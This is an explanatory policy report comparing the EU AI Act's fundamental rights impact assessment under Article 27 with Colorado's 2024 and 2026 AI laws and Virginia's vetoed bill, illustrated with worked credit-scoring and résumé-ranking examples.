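Article 27 of the EU AI Act covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, such as education, health care or social housing, for nearly every use in Annex III. It also covers any organisation that uses AI to assess consumers' creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

| Deployer and use | FRIA? | Reason |
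|---|---|---|
| City council assessing welfare claims | Yes | Public body |
| City council sifting job applications | Yes | Public body |
| Supermarket chain sifting job applications | No | Private, and provides no public service |
| Private university monitoring exams | Probably | Education is a public service |
| Bank scoring people who want a loan | Yes | Credit scoring is covered for all deployers |
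| Bank looking for payment fraud | No | Annex III excludes fraud detection from credit scoring |
| Insurer pricing health cover | Yes | Covered for all deployers |
| Public water company controlling supply | No | Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure |
| Public hospital using AI in a scanner | No | High-risk as a product, outside Annex III |

The council and the supermarket might use identical software and reject the same candidate for the same bad reason, yet only the council has to do a FRIA. One legal argument for this distinction is that human rights law binds public bodies more directly than private companies, but the harm to the candidate is the same. Private employers do most hiring, and legislators could have covered large employers as they did private banks and insurers. Private employers must still meet the Article 26 duties and comply with discrimination and data protection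 law, but they do not have to assess the effects on rights as a whole in advance.

The hospital's exemption is easier to defend on safety grounds, because an outside body must examine the scanner before it is sold. But that examination does not establish whether this hospital's staff will follow the scanner's output too readily, or whether some of its patients will get worse results.

### The six elements

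Article 27(1) lists what the assessment must contain:

- (a) the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose;
- (b) the period of use and its frequency;
- (c) the categories of people and groups whom the use is likely to affect;
- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the information that the developer supplies;
- (e) how the deployer will carry out human oversight, according to the instructions for use;
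- (f) what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

The list does not require the deployer to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Only element (e) clearly concerns a measure that reduces harm beforehand, while element (f) covers what happens after something has gone wrong. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the European Parliament's June 2023 version required more, including detailed mitigation plans and the specific risks to marginalised or vulnerable groups. A deployer could therefore describe a serious risk in an honest FRIA and still use the system without breaching Article 27. It would be in a similar position to an American agency under NEPA, although other laws might well forbid what the FRIA describes.

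The duty applies to the first use. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the developer's existing impact assessment. A council whose thirty offices follow the same procedure therefore doesn't need to write thirty assessments. But relying on existing assessments could also defeat their purpose. If a developer offers a ready-made assessment to two hundred bank customers, many will probably use it, and elements (c) to (f) will then describe an average bank rather than the one using the system. How far deployers can rely on existing assessments depends largely on how strictly authorities interpret "similar".

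A deployer must update the information if it "considers" that any element has changed or is out of date. Because this duty depends on the deployer's own opinion, an organisation that never looks for changes has little it must update. The monitoring duty in Article 26 partly addresses this problem. Deployers of older systems may not have to carry out the assessment at all, because the exemption for systems on the market before the cut-off date also covers deployers.

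Once the FRIA is complete, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and submit the filled-in template. For a bank, this authority is normally the financial supervisor. The deployer doesn't need to wait for a reply or get approval. It may be exempt from notifying if an authority has allowed the system into use without the normal conformity assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security. Deployers that are public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in the EU database when they register. Banks don't have to, so a bank's applicants may never learn how it expected the system to affect them.

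### A bank's credit-scoring system

The bank from the earlier example would have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It could find some of the required information in the developer's instructions, but would have to supply the rest itself.

| Element | From the developer's instructions | Only from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Process | What the score predicts, and the loans for which the developer designed it | The loans it will cover, the cut-off, and whether a low score alone leads to refusal |
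| (b) Period and frequency | How long the model should stay accurate without an update | The start date, and whether the bank also rescores existing customers |
| (c) People affected | The groups on which the developer tested the system | Who applies to this bank, and who depends on the loan |
| (d) Risks of harm | Error rates, including known weak spots | How many of its applicants the errors will hit, and what a refusal costs them |
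| (e) Human oversight | What the screen shows, and when to distrust a score | Who reviews refusals, with how much time and authority |
| (f) If harm occurs | How to report a fault | Who can switch the system off, and how applicants complain |

Suppose that, according to the instructions, the system wrongly refuses 15% of creditworthy applicants with short credit histories and about 2% of everyone else. In the developer's tests, only 2% of applicants had short histories, so the overall error rate was 2.2%. At this bank, 8% have short histories, because it has many branches in areas where recent immigrants live. Of its 10,000 creditworthy applicants a year, the system will wrongly refuse about 120 of the 800 with short histories and 180 of the other 9,200. That total is the 300 people in the earlier example, or 3%. If the bank had copied the developer's 2.2% rate into its FRIA, it would have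 expected 220 wrongful refusals.

To test its planned review of applications just below the cut-off, the bank runs the system before launch on past customers who repaid their loans, so that any refusal is clearly a mistake, and asks loan officers to review the cases without telling them the outcome. Scaled up to a year's applicants, the results look like this:

| Creditworthy applicants | Wrongly refused by the system | Approved after review | Still refused |
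|---|---|---|---|
| 800 with short histories | 120 (15%) | 40 | 80 (10%) |
| 9,200 others | 180 (2%) | 160 | 20 (0.2%) |
| All 10,000 | 300 (3%) | 200 | 100 (1%) |

The review corrects two thirds of wrongful refusals overall, but only a third of those affecting applicants with short histories, compared with nearly nine in ten of those affecting other applicants. People with short histories often score so far below the cut-off that no officer sees their file. They were about eight times as likely as other applicants to be wrongly refused before the review, and are 46 times as likely after it. The developer could not have predicted this increase, because it depends on which files the bank sends for review. The bank can fix much of the disparity by sending an officer every refusal of someone with a short history.

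The bank can learn little from the test about applicants whom its old process would have turned away. If that process also disadvantaged immigrants, the true figures may be worse.

Element (e) also needs a realistic answer. An officer with 60 files to review in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. The instructions may require staff to check a low score against payslips and rent records, but if that takes twenty minutes, the bank has to hire more officers or admit that the check will not happen. For element (f), the bank might decide that a named manager will suspend automatic refusals if the error rate for any group passes a set level, and that it will then reopen earlier refusals. Reopening them matters because a complaint process helps only people who suspect a mistake, and a refused applicant usually has no way of knowing that one was made.

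The bank may also want to check whether the system treats ethnic groups differently. Until recently this was hard to do lawfully, because data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. The new Article 4a allows deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The bank must keep the data secure, share it with nobody else and delete it once it has corrected the bias. Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias, so the bank need not check unless another law requires it to.

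Article 27 does not clearly require most of this work. A bank could write that the system "may disadvantage applicants with short credit histories" and that "loan officers review borderline cases". Both statements would be true, and together they arguably cover elements (d) and (e), but they would hide the main problem, which only appears in the numbers.

Another weak point is that the Act requires the developer's instructions to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", so the bank may have to ask for the 15% figure. If the developer refuses, the bank can still estimate the figure from past customers, provided that enough of them had short histories.

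### The Commission's draft template

The template that deployers must submit is not yet final. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced the first official draft and an explanatory notice on 16 November 2026, more than three months after these duties were originally due to start. The AI Office wrote the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA).

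The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1) and uses questions to guide deployers through the elements. The explanatory notice covers which deployers need a FRIA, when they must do it, and how the duty relates to the developer's obligations. On paper, the Act's division of work is fairly clear. The deployer starts from what the developer has reported and adds details of its own procedures, staff and population. It need not repeat the developer's tests, but it cannot assume that a system that meets the Act's requirements will be harmless when the deployer uses it, since that would make the FRIA redundant.

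The template follows Article 27(1), so it will probably share that article's main omission, which is that none of the six elements covers the decision whether to deploy the system. An extra question about why the deployer considers the remaining risk acceptable would make deployers explain their reasoning to a regulator. The Commission may hesitate to add it, since a template meant to simplify compliance can hardly create a duty that the Act leaves out, but it could make the question optional.

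Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and the Commission plans an online version for them to fill in on its AI Act information platform. The Commission is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027. Deployers who wanted to test the draft on one of their own systems had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer. If too many volunteered, the AI Office may choose among them to balance uses, sizes and countries.

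The template must also let deployers reuse a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which many of them have to write anyway. Under the 2024 text of Article 27(4), a FRIA was to "complement" an existing DPIA, which left it unclear how much of the DPIA a deployer had to repeat. Since the July 2026 amendments, the deployer may refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. Our bank could reuse its description of the applicants and perhaps some of the risks. It would probably have to write more about human oversight and harms that have little to do with personal data, such as a family losing the house it hoped to buy.

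Combining the two documents can still produce a long one. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* is 64 pages, with separate parts on whether each assessment is needed and long passages on data protection law. A small public office might well put its effort into completing such a form and have little left for thinking about the people affected.

Article 27 does not require a deployer to talk to those people. Recital 96 suggests that deployers involve stakeholders where appropriate. The preprint *Proposing PaFRIA* notes this and proposes a participatory process for FRIAs. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have published *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, a five-phase guide mainly for public bodies. An afternoon with debt advisers and immigrant organisations would cost the bank little. They may know things that the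 developer's data would not show, for instance that some applicants go to expensive lenders after one refusal because they assume that every bank will say no.

### Rating the effect on each right

The best-developed method for judging which of the listed risks are serious comes from the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, which supervises the public sector in Catalonia and private bodies with public functions. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, led the working group that developed it. His earlier paper, *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), sets out the origins of the duty and the elements of a possible template.

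In *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, Rijo (2026) reports that APDCAT presented the method in January 2025, after applying it to four real cases, and released free software that guides organisations through it on 7 October 2026. The user describes the system, selects the rights it may affect, gives each right four ratings, enters mitigation measures and then recalculates the residual risk. The software runs on the user's own computer and exports a report. An APDCAT official said that Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were using the method as a reference by late 2025.

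The assessor rates likelihood by how probable the harm is and how many of the people concerned are exposed to it. The assessor rates severity by how grave the harm is and how much effort it would take to overcome or reverse it. Each of these four ratings runs from low to very high, and the assessor combines them into an overall level for that right.

The obvious right for the bank to start with is the right not to suffer discrimination. The bank might rate the probability of harm as high, since the system wrongly refuses 15% of creditworthy applicants with short credit histories. It might also rate the gravity as high where the loan is a mortgage. Sending all refusals of these applicants to an officer would lower the probability, and a quick way to reapply would lower the effort needed to remedy the harm, but neither measure would reduce the gravity of losing a house.

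Exposure is harder to rate because it depends on which group the bank counts. Applicants with short histories are only 8% of all applicants, so exposure looks low across the whole pool, but it is very high among recent immigrants. Counting all applicants makes almost any harm to a minority look minor, so the bank should rate exposure within the group that faces the harm. An assessor who wanted a lower rating could easily count all applicants instead.

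Many lawyers will be uneasy about rating risks to rights at all. A court hearing a discrimination claim has to decide whether the bank had sufficient justification for treating the applicant worse, and whether the bank had rated the risk "medium" does not affect that decision. Ratings also encourage trade-offs. A bank might strengthen its data security and think this makes up for a somewhat higher risk of discrimination, though the applicants it refuses gain nothing from the better security.

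A version of the method for EU-funded researchers partly addresses the second worry. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets it out as ethics advice for the Commission's research department, and it is not official EU guidance. It uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). An assessor therefore can't offset a high risk to one right with a low risk to another. Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, adds everything into one total.

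The first worry remains, because no rating can show that an interference with a right is lawful. The ratings still seem useful, because they help a bank with limited staff decide which problems to deal with first, and rating each right before and after mitigation shows whether a measure is expected to change anything. But the bank should treat legality as a separate question, and stop a plainly discriminatory practice even if it affects few people and is rated "low".

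### Whether deployers can anticipate harms

Each of these methods works only as well as the person filling in the form. APDCAT says that its software's results depend on the information and judgements that the organisation enters. If the person doesn't notice that a system may affect a right, they won't select that right and the software won't assess it.

*Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (FRA, 2025) gives good reason to expect such gaps. The report, published in December, found that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess or mitigate risks to fundamental rights systematically, and that awareness of the different rights remains low. In an accompanying press release, the agency called for clear and consistent guidance on FRIAs (FRA, 2025). The finding concerns what people know before they have an official template, so it doesn't show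 how much a good template would help. A list of rights would probably remind a bank to consider discrimination, but it seems less likely to lead the bank to discover that its own review process does not help most applicants with short credit histories.

APDCAT's four cases are also limited evidence. The Turin university said they showed that avoiding long checklists could streamline the procedure. That finding is useful, but it concerns effort, and a short procedure may miss as many harms as a long one. Specialists who helped design a method are also likely to apply it better than a busy compliance officer.

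The AI Office's planned test could provide better evidence, depending on what it measures. Volunteers applying the template to their own systems will find confusing questions and can report how long the work took. They can't report harms they failed to think of, and organisations that volunteer probably take the subject more seriously than most. The AI Office could learn more by having two teams assess the same system separately, one from the deployer and one that includes people the system affects, and comparing the harms they list. A year later, it could check complaints about the system for harms that neither team listed.

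## Colorado's 2024 AI Act: linked duties for developers and deployers

Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 and signed a lighter law to replace it two years later, when companies were weeks away from having to comply, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The repealed Act is still the clearest example of a risk assessment duty written for both developers and deployers. The EU AI Act spreads their duties over several articles that differ in scope and purpose. Colorado's Act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), put them in two neighbouring sections, held both parties to the same standard of care against the same harm, and required the developer to give the deployer what it needed for its own assessment.

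### Algorithmic discrimination and "substantial factor"

The Act covered only one harm, algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics included age, disability, race, religion, sex, reproductive health and limited proficiency in English. Under the Act, the exam-monitoring company would therefore have had to consider the risk of wrongly flagging disabled candidates, but not the intrusion of filming candidates' bedrooms.

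The Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination appears to cover disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination, according to *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief by Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice affects one group more heavily than another. Most discrimination by AI systems is probably of this kind, since few developers set out to exclude anyone.

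The word "unlawful" narrowed the definition of algorithmic discrimination. Rice and colleagues suggest that the bill's sponsor may have wanted to clarify that existing discrimination law applies to AI, without expanding that law. Under US employment law, an employer can defend a practice that produces unequal results by showing that the job requires it. Unequal results were therefore a reason to investigate but did not prove algorithmic discrimination. The definition also excluded self-testing for bias, so a company could test a discriminatory system without breaking the law.

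An AI system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. Consequential decisions were those with a significant effect on a Colorado resident's access to education, work, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on what these cost. A substantial factor had to meet three conditions:

- an AI system generates it;
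- it assists in making the decision;
- it is capable of altering the outcome.

The Act's definition of "substantial factor" required only the capacity to change the result, a lower bar than the term suggests. A score that a recruiter glances at before deciding could have qualified, so adding a human reviewer would not have taken a system outside the Act. In September 2024, the Colorado Department of Law asked the public whether the definition was clear enough (*Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for Colorado’s Anti-Discrimination in AI Act* (2024)). The Act also excluded eighteen technologies, from calculators to spell-checkers, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Because of that condition, most of the exclusions had no effect.

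The Act covered more deployers than the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment does. A private supermarket chain that uses AI to screen job applications does not need the EU assessment but would have needed an impact assessment under the Colorado Act. A bank counted as compliant if regulators examined it under published guidance that was at least as strict as the Act and required regular audits for discrimination. The federal guidance on model risk would probably not have met that test, because it deals with the bank's financial losses.

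### What the developer owed

Section 6-1-1702 required a developer to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Rice and colleagues think this ruled out strict liability, which would have made a developer responsible for any discrimination, however careful it had been. Enforcers would probably have asked whether the developer's precautions were proportionate, given the circumstances and industry standards. A 2024 California bill and a 2021 proposal in Washington, DC, would instead have prohibited algorithmic discrimination outright.

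The developer's duty of care covered only risks from the system's "intended and contracted uses". If the credit-scoring company's contract with a bank covered loans, and the bank's property arm used the score to screen tenants, the company's duty of care probably did not extend to the tenants. But the company still had to give deployers a statement of reasonably foreseeable uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses. If it could foresee tenant screening, it would have had to warn about it, but not to redesign the product to prevent it. This is close to the narrower reading of Article 9 of the EU AI Act.

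The developer also had to give deployers documents covering:

- the type of data it used for training, in summary;
- the system's purpose, intended benefits and known or foreseeable limitations, including risks of discrimination;
- how it evaluated the system before sale, and what it did to reduce those risks;
- how people should use and monitor the system, and how they should not use it;
- anything else the deployer needed to meet its own duties.

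The last item linked the two sections by requiring developers to give deployers the information for an impact assessment. The Act named model cards and dataset cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model or a dataset, as ways to provide it. But developers had to provide it only "to the extent feasible", and they could withhold trade secrets. Civil society groups saw the trade secret exception as a loophole, according to Rice and colleagues. If a developer had treated its error rates for each group as a trade secret, the deployer's assessment would have lacked them, possibly without either party breaking the law.

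Besides these documents, the developer had to publish a statement on its website or in a public inventory, summarising the types of high-risk system it offered and how it managed the risk of discrimination. The developer had to keep the statement accurate and update it within 90 days of substantially modifying a system. A job applicant could have learned from the statement that a vendor tested for bias, but probably not what the tests found.

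A second 90-day limit applied to problems that emerged after sale. The period began when the developer found through its own testing that a deployed system had caused, or was reasonably likely to have caused, discrimination, or when it received a credible report of discrimination from a deployer. Within that period, the developer had to disclose the known or foreseeable risks to the attorney general and all known deployers. Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, the model for Colorado's law, would not have required a report to the attorney general.

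Rice and colleagues describe significant pushback from industry, which argued that developers are badly placed to discover discrimination by their customers. They add that it may be hard to tell a biased decision about one person from an illegal pattern. The first objection is weakened by the fact that the developer's deadline did not start to run until it had found the problem or heard about it. A bigger flaw was that the developer might never hear, because a deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to notify the attorney general but no duty to tell the developer. If the developer never heard, its other customers would have gone on using the system without a warning.

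### What the deployer owed

Section 6-1-1703 held deployers to the same standard of reasonable care as developers, but did not limit their duty to intended and contracted uses. A bank that used a credit score to screen tenants would have been responsible for the resulting discrimination even if the developer was not.

The deployer needed a risk management policy and programme that named the principles, processes and staff it used to find and reduce risks of discrimination. One programme could cover all of the deployer's systems. The programme had to be reasonable given NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, as well as the deployer's size, the systems it used and the data they processed.

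It then had to complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system, or for a comparable set of systems. The assessment had seven elements:

1. the system's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits;
2. whether its use poses known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, what they are, and what the deployer has done about them;
3. the categories of data that go in and the outputs that come out;
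4. the categories of data the deployer used to customise the system, if it did so;
5. the metrics for judging performance and known limitations;
6. the measures taken to be open about the system, including telling people that it is in use;
7. monitoring and safeguards after launch, including oversight and how the deployer deals with problems.

Only the second element required an analysis of harm, and the Act did not prescribe a way to measure it. Rice and colleagues contrast this with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires specific audits of hiring tools and has drawn criticism for using undeveloped or unsuitable metrics. Colorado avoided that problem, but civil society groups feared that companies would have too much freedom to declare their own systems fair.

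The duty was stronger than the EU's in two ways. The deployer had to repeat the assessment at least once a year and within 90 days after a substantial modification became available, whereas under Article 27 of the EU AI Act a deployer updates its assessment when it considers that something has changed. An assessment that followed a modification also had to state how far the actual use had matched the developer's intended uses. Separately, the deployer had to check every year that the system was not causing discrimination.

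The second strength was the duty of care, which has no counterpart in Article 27. If a Colorado deployer had ignored a serious risk after it was recorded in writing, the record would have been good evidence against the deployer. The EU's rule is stricter on timing, because Article 27 requires the assessment before first use, while Colorado's Act did not expressly require the first assessment before the first decision.

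Deployers had to keep every assessment and its records for at least three years after they last deployed the system. The attorney general could demand these documents, but the public could not get them through the state's open records law. Deployers also had to notify people affected by a decision beforehand. After an adverse decision, they had to give the main reasons and offer a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal, normally to a human. These rights could help a person fix a mistake in their own case but would seldom have revealed a pattern, because an applicant cannot see how the system treated everyone else.

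### The exemption for small deployers

A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees could skip the programme, impact assessment and website statement required of larger deployers. It could not train the system on its own data, and it could use the system only for the uses the developer had disclosed. If the developer had supplied an impact assessment with similar content, the deployer had to make it available to consumers. The deployer still had a duty of care and had to provide the individual notices.

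James Maroney, the Connecticut senator behind Senate Bill 2, defended that bill's equivalent exemption on the grounds that small businesses have few resources and often buy off-the-shelf products such as hiring tools. Rice and colleagues point out that the Federal Trade Commission took a different view in 2023, when it acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using off-the-shelf AI without adequate testing or monitoring.

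A deployer's number of employees is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. A recruitment agency with 40 staff might screen 50,000 people a year, while a factory with 500 might hire ten. The 2024 California bill had a better test, exempting deployers from impact assessments only if they had fewer than 25 employees and their tools affected fewer than 1,000 people a year.

### How the Act took account of control

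The impact assessment had to contain the seven elements only to the extent that the information was "reasonably known by or available to the deployer". A deployer did not have to reverse-engineer a model to describe its training data. But because the standard was reasonableness, a deployer probably could not have excused a gap by saying it had never asked for the relevant documents, such as the developer's description of how it evaluated the system.

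The Act also treated anyone who made an "intentional and substantial modification" to a system as a developer, with a developer's duties. Such a modification was a deliberate change that created any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Colorado's test was based directly on the change's effect on risk, which makes more sense than the EU's partial reliance on whether the original developer had planned for the change. However, a deployer had to assess a change before it could know which duties it had.

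Changes that a system made by continuing to learn after sale did not count as modifications if the deployer had described them in advance in its first impact assessment and the technical documentation included them. Without this rule, a deployer might have been treated as a developer without taking any action.

Becoming a developer was less burdensome in Colorado than it is in the EU, where it brings the full Article 9 duty. A Colorado deployer that modified a system and kept it for its own use mainly took on the developer's duty of care and the duty to report discrimination. It did not have to produce the documents that developers had to give customers.

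### The presumption of reasonable care

The Colorado General Assembly gave only the attorney general the power to enforce the Act. It also gave companies an incentive to complete the required paperwork. If a developer or deployer had complied with its section of the Act and with any rules the attorney general made, the court would presume that it had used reasonable care. The attorney general could rebut this presumption by proving otherwise.

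The attorney general could defeat the presumption by showing that the company had not complied, for example because it had missed a yearly assessment, which was also a violation in itself. Even if the company's files were complete, the attorney general could try to prove a lack of care. An email showing that managers knew of a serious risk and chose to do nothing might have been enough.

The drafting was slightly circular, because a company earned the presumption of reasonable care by complying with a section that itself required reasonable care. Read literally, this would have made the presumption useless, since a company would have had to prove its care before it could be presumed. A court would probably have taken "complied" to refer to the specific duties, such as providing documents, completing assessments and giving notices.

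Under the Act's text alone, the presumption depended more on complete documentation than on whether the system was fair. Rules could have changed that, for instance by requiring deployers to measure error rates for each group. The Colorado Department of Law asked what else should be required for the presumption, and how far deployers should be able to rely on other parties' testing. The second question was harder, because if deployers could rely fully on the vendor's tests, nobody would examine how the system worked on their own applicants, but if they couldn't rely on those tests at all, hundreds of customers would repeat the same work.

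Small deployers could qualify for the presumption with fewer duties. The law firm Benesch describes two tiers of duties, with every deployer required to review its systems yearly, inform consumers, and offer corrections and appeals. But the yearly review was in subsection (3), which did not apply to exempt small deployers, so they may have had even fewer duties than Benesch suggests.

The presumption applied only when the attorney general enforced the Act. A rejected applicant could not sue under the Act but could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, where the presumption did not protect the employer.

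A company that had violated the Act could also use a defence to escape liability. It had to prove that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise followed both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent. The defence gave companies a reason to look for problems, which the 90-day reporting duties did not, because those applied only once a company had discovered a problem.

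### A résumé-ranking tool

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that ranks résumés, and a delivery company in Denver with 400 employees uses it to decide whom to interview for dispatcher jobs. In the first year, 200 men and 250 women apply. The tool advances 60 of the men (30%) and 45 of the women (18%). The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.6.

US employers have long checked such ratios against the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which use a rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is a sign of disparate impact. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference here, because a tool equally likely to advance a man or a woman would produce one this large only about three times in a thousand.

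The guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that they are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. By October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But an employer could still be liable for disparate impact without the guidelines, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains, so it would still want to know its ratio.

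The company looks for a cause and finds one when it separates applicants who have been out of work for more than a year:

| Applicants | Men advanced | Women advanced |
|---|---|---|
| No long career gap | 60 of 180 (33%) | 45 of 135 (33%) |
| Long career gap | 0 of 20 | 0 of 115 |
| All | 60 of 200 (30%) | 45 of 250 (18%) |

By default, the tool deducts a few points for a long gap, but customers can increase the deduction. The company set it to the maximum because it wanted reliable staff. At that setting, nobody with a long gap gets an interview.

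A careful vendor would have expected the maximum deduction to hurt women, because they leave work to look after children or relatives more often than men do. Amazon's résumé-ranking model, reported in 2018, was a well-known warning. It learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) recalls. The vendor also could not have relied on hiding each applicant's sex from the tool. Earlier research cited in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when protected characteristics are not among the inputs.

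A common test would have missed the problem. Testers submit the same résumé under two names, such as a man's and a woman's, and compare the results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 Black–White pairs for each of fourteen language models and 48,048 male–female pairs for each of thirteen. A vendor can run such a test before sale, but both copies would show the same career gap, so this tool would score them the same. The vendor also needed to test realistic résumés at every setting it offered and examine the results for people with gaps separately.

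A vendor cannot tell from past cases which group its tool will disadvantage. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes a large experiment in which several language models gave higher scores to female-associated names and lower scores to Black male-associated ones. It also cites a 2026 audit in which ties and candidate order mattered about as much as demographic effects. If the vendor replaced its ranking model with a language model, it would have to test again, with the résumés in varied orders.

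The company advertises through a back-to-work programme, so 46% of its female applicants have a long gap, compared with 10% of the men. Suppose the figures in the vendor's test data were 10% and 5%. Even at the maximum setting, the vendor's ratio would have been about 0.95, which looks harmless. The vendor could have seen that this setting excluded everyone with a long gap, but only the company could have worked out how many of its female applicants that would be.

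The company is also the only party that knows how its recruiters behave. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes an experiment in which 528 people followed a moderately biased AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time. The vendor should have anticipated such deference in general, but only the company can check whether its recruiters ever open a low-ranked résumé. The company also has the staff records that could show whether people with career gaps make worse dispatchers. If they do not, it will struggle to defend the setting as a requirement of the job.

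In its documents, the vendor should have explained the deduction, given test results by sex and career gap at each setting, and told customers to compare the rates for their own applicants. The company's first assessment could not have contained this year's figures, but it could have included a forecast from running last year's applicants through the tool. The next assessment should have recorded the 30% and 18% figures under metrics, and the cause and remedy under risks. A sensible remedy would be to remove the deduction and reconsider everyone it had excluded. Under monitoring, the company should have stated who checks the rates and how often.

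Turning up the deduction probably did not make the company a developer, because the vendor had built the control and the risk was arguably already part of the product. The answer would be different if the company had retrained the tool on its past dispatchers, most of them men, and the tool had begun to favour hobbies common among men. The company would then have created a new and foreseeable risk itself.

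Once the company discovered that the tool had caused algorithmic discrimination, it had 90 days to notify the attorney general. But because the definition covered only *unlawful* impact, the company could have known about the 0.6 ratio for months and maintained that it had discovered no algorithmic discrimination, since it believed the job justified the setting. The Act did not require the company to tell the vendor. If the company had done so, and its report was credible, the vendor would have had to alert its other customers, some of whom might have been using the same setting. That warning could have helped far more people than the company's own fix.

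Suppose the vendor and the company both had complete files and the attorney general sued. The best evidence against the vendor might be an engineer's message warning that the maximum setting would shut out mothers. The best evidence against the company might be that its recruitment software had shown the rates for men and women all year and nobody had looked, which would suggest that its yearly review was a formality. If the company had instead found the problem in that review and fixed it, it could have tried the defence for companies that find and cure their own violations.

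### Virginia's vetoed bill

Both chambers of Virginia's legislature narrowly passed a similar bill, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, in February 2025 (Baker Botts, *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill*). Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March, although observers saw it as friendlier to business than Colorado's Act (Davis Polk, *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting “algorithmic discrimination”*, 2025). The House sustained the veto on 2 April. The bill would have taken effect in July 2026 (Plural Policy, 2025).

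Virginia Governor Youngkin argued in *Governor's Veto* (2025) that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and other matters already protected consumers. He called the bill's framework too rigid for a fast-moving industry and especially burdensome for small firms and startups without large compliance departments, and he expected the state to lose jobs and investment because of it. Consumer groups opposed the bill as too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) argues that loopholes and exemptions would have made it almost meaningless in practice.

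Youngkin's point about existing laws is only partly convincing. Discrimination law lets a rejected applicant bring a claim, but it does not generally require the employer to compare its selection rates for men and women beforehand, and an applicant who never learns of a difference is unlikely to sue. The burden on small firms is a better objection. An exemption like Colorado's would have addressed much of it, but would have left those firms' applicants without an assessment.

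## Colorado's 2026 law: disclosure in place of assessment

Colorado's second AI law keeps most of the notices and appeals in the 2024 Act but drops the duties to look for discrimination in advance. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

### How the 2024 Act fell

Governor Polis signed the 2024 Act with a statement of "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). Five other leading Colorado Democrats raised similar concerns and pressed the legislature for a delay, including Attorney General Phil Weiser, who alone would have had the power to enforce the Act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that Polis and Weiser both thought a patchwork of state rules would hold back the technology sector.

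Businesses wanted lighter duties as well as more time. Senate Bill 25-318, considered in spring 2025, would have removed the duty of reasonable care and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. It failed, and in a special session that August the legislature only moved the starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. A state working group then proposed a replacement. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, the proposal let lenders send one combined notice and let schools use their existing federal disclosure procedures, both of which the final law allows.

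On 9 April 2026, before the legislature had acted on a replacement, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser in federal court. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI made six constitutional claims, mainly about free speech and equal protection. In its complaint, xAI (2026) described the Act as an attempt to build the state's "preferred views" into AI systems.

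The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. This fitted a wider federal campaign, since a December 2025 executive order had set up an AI litigation task force, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law*.

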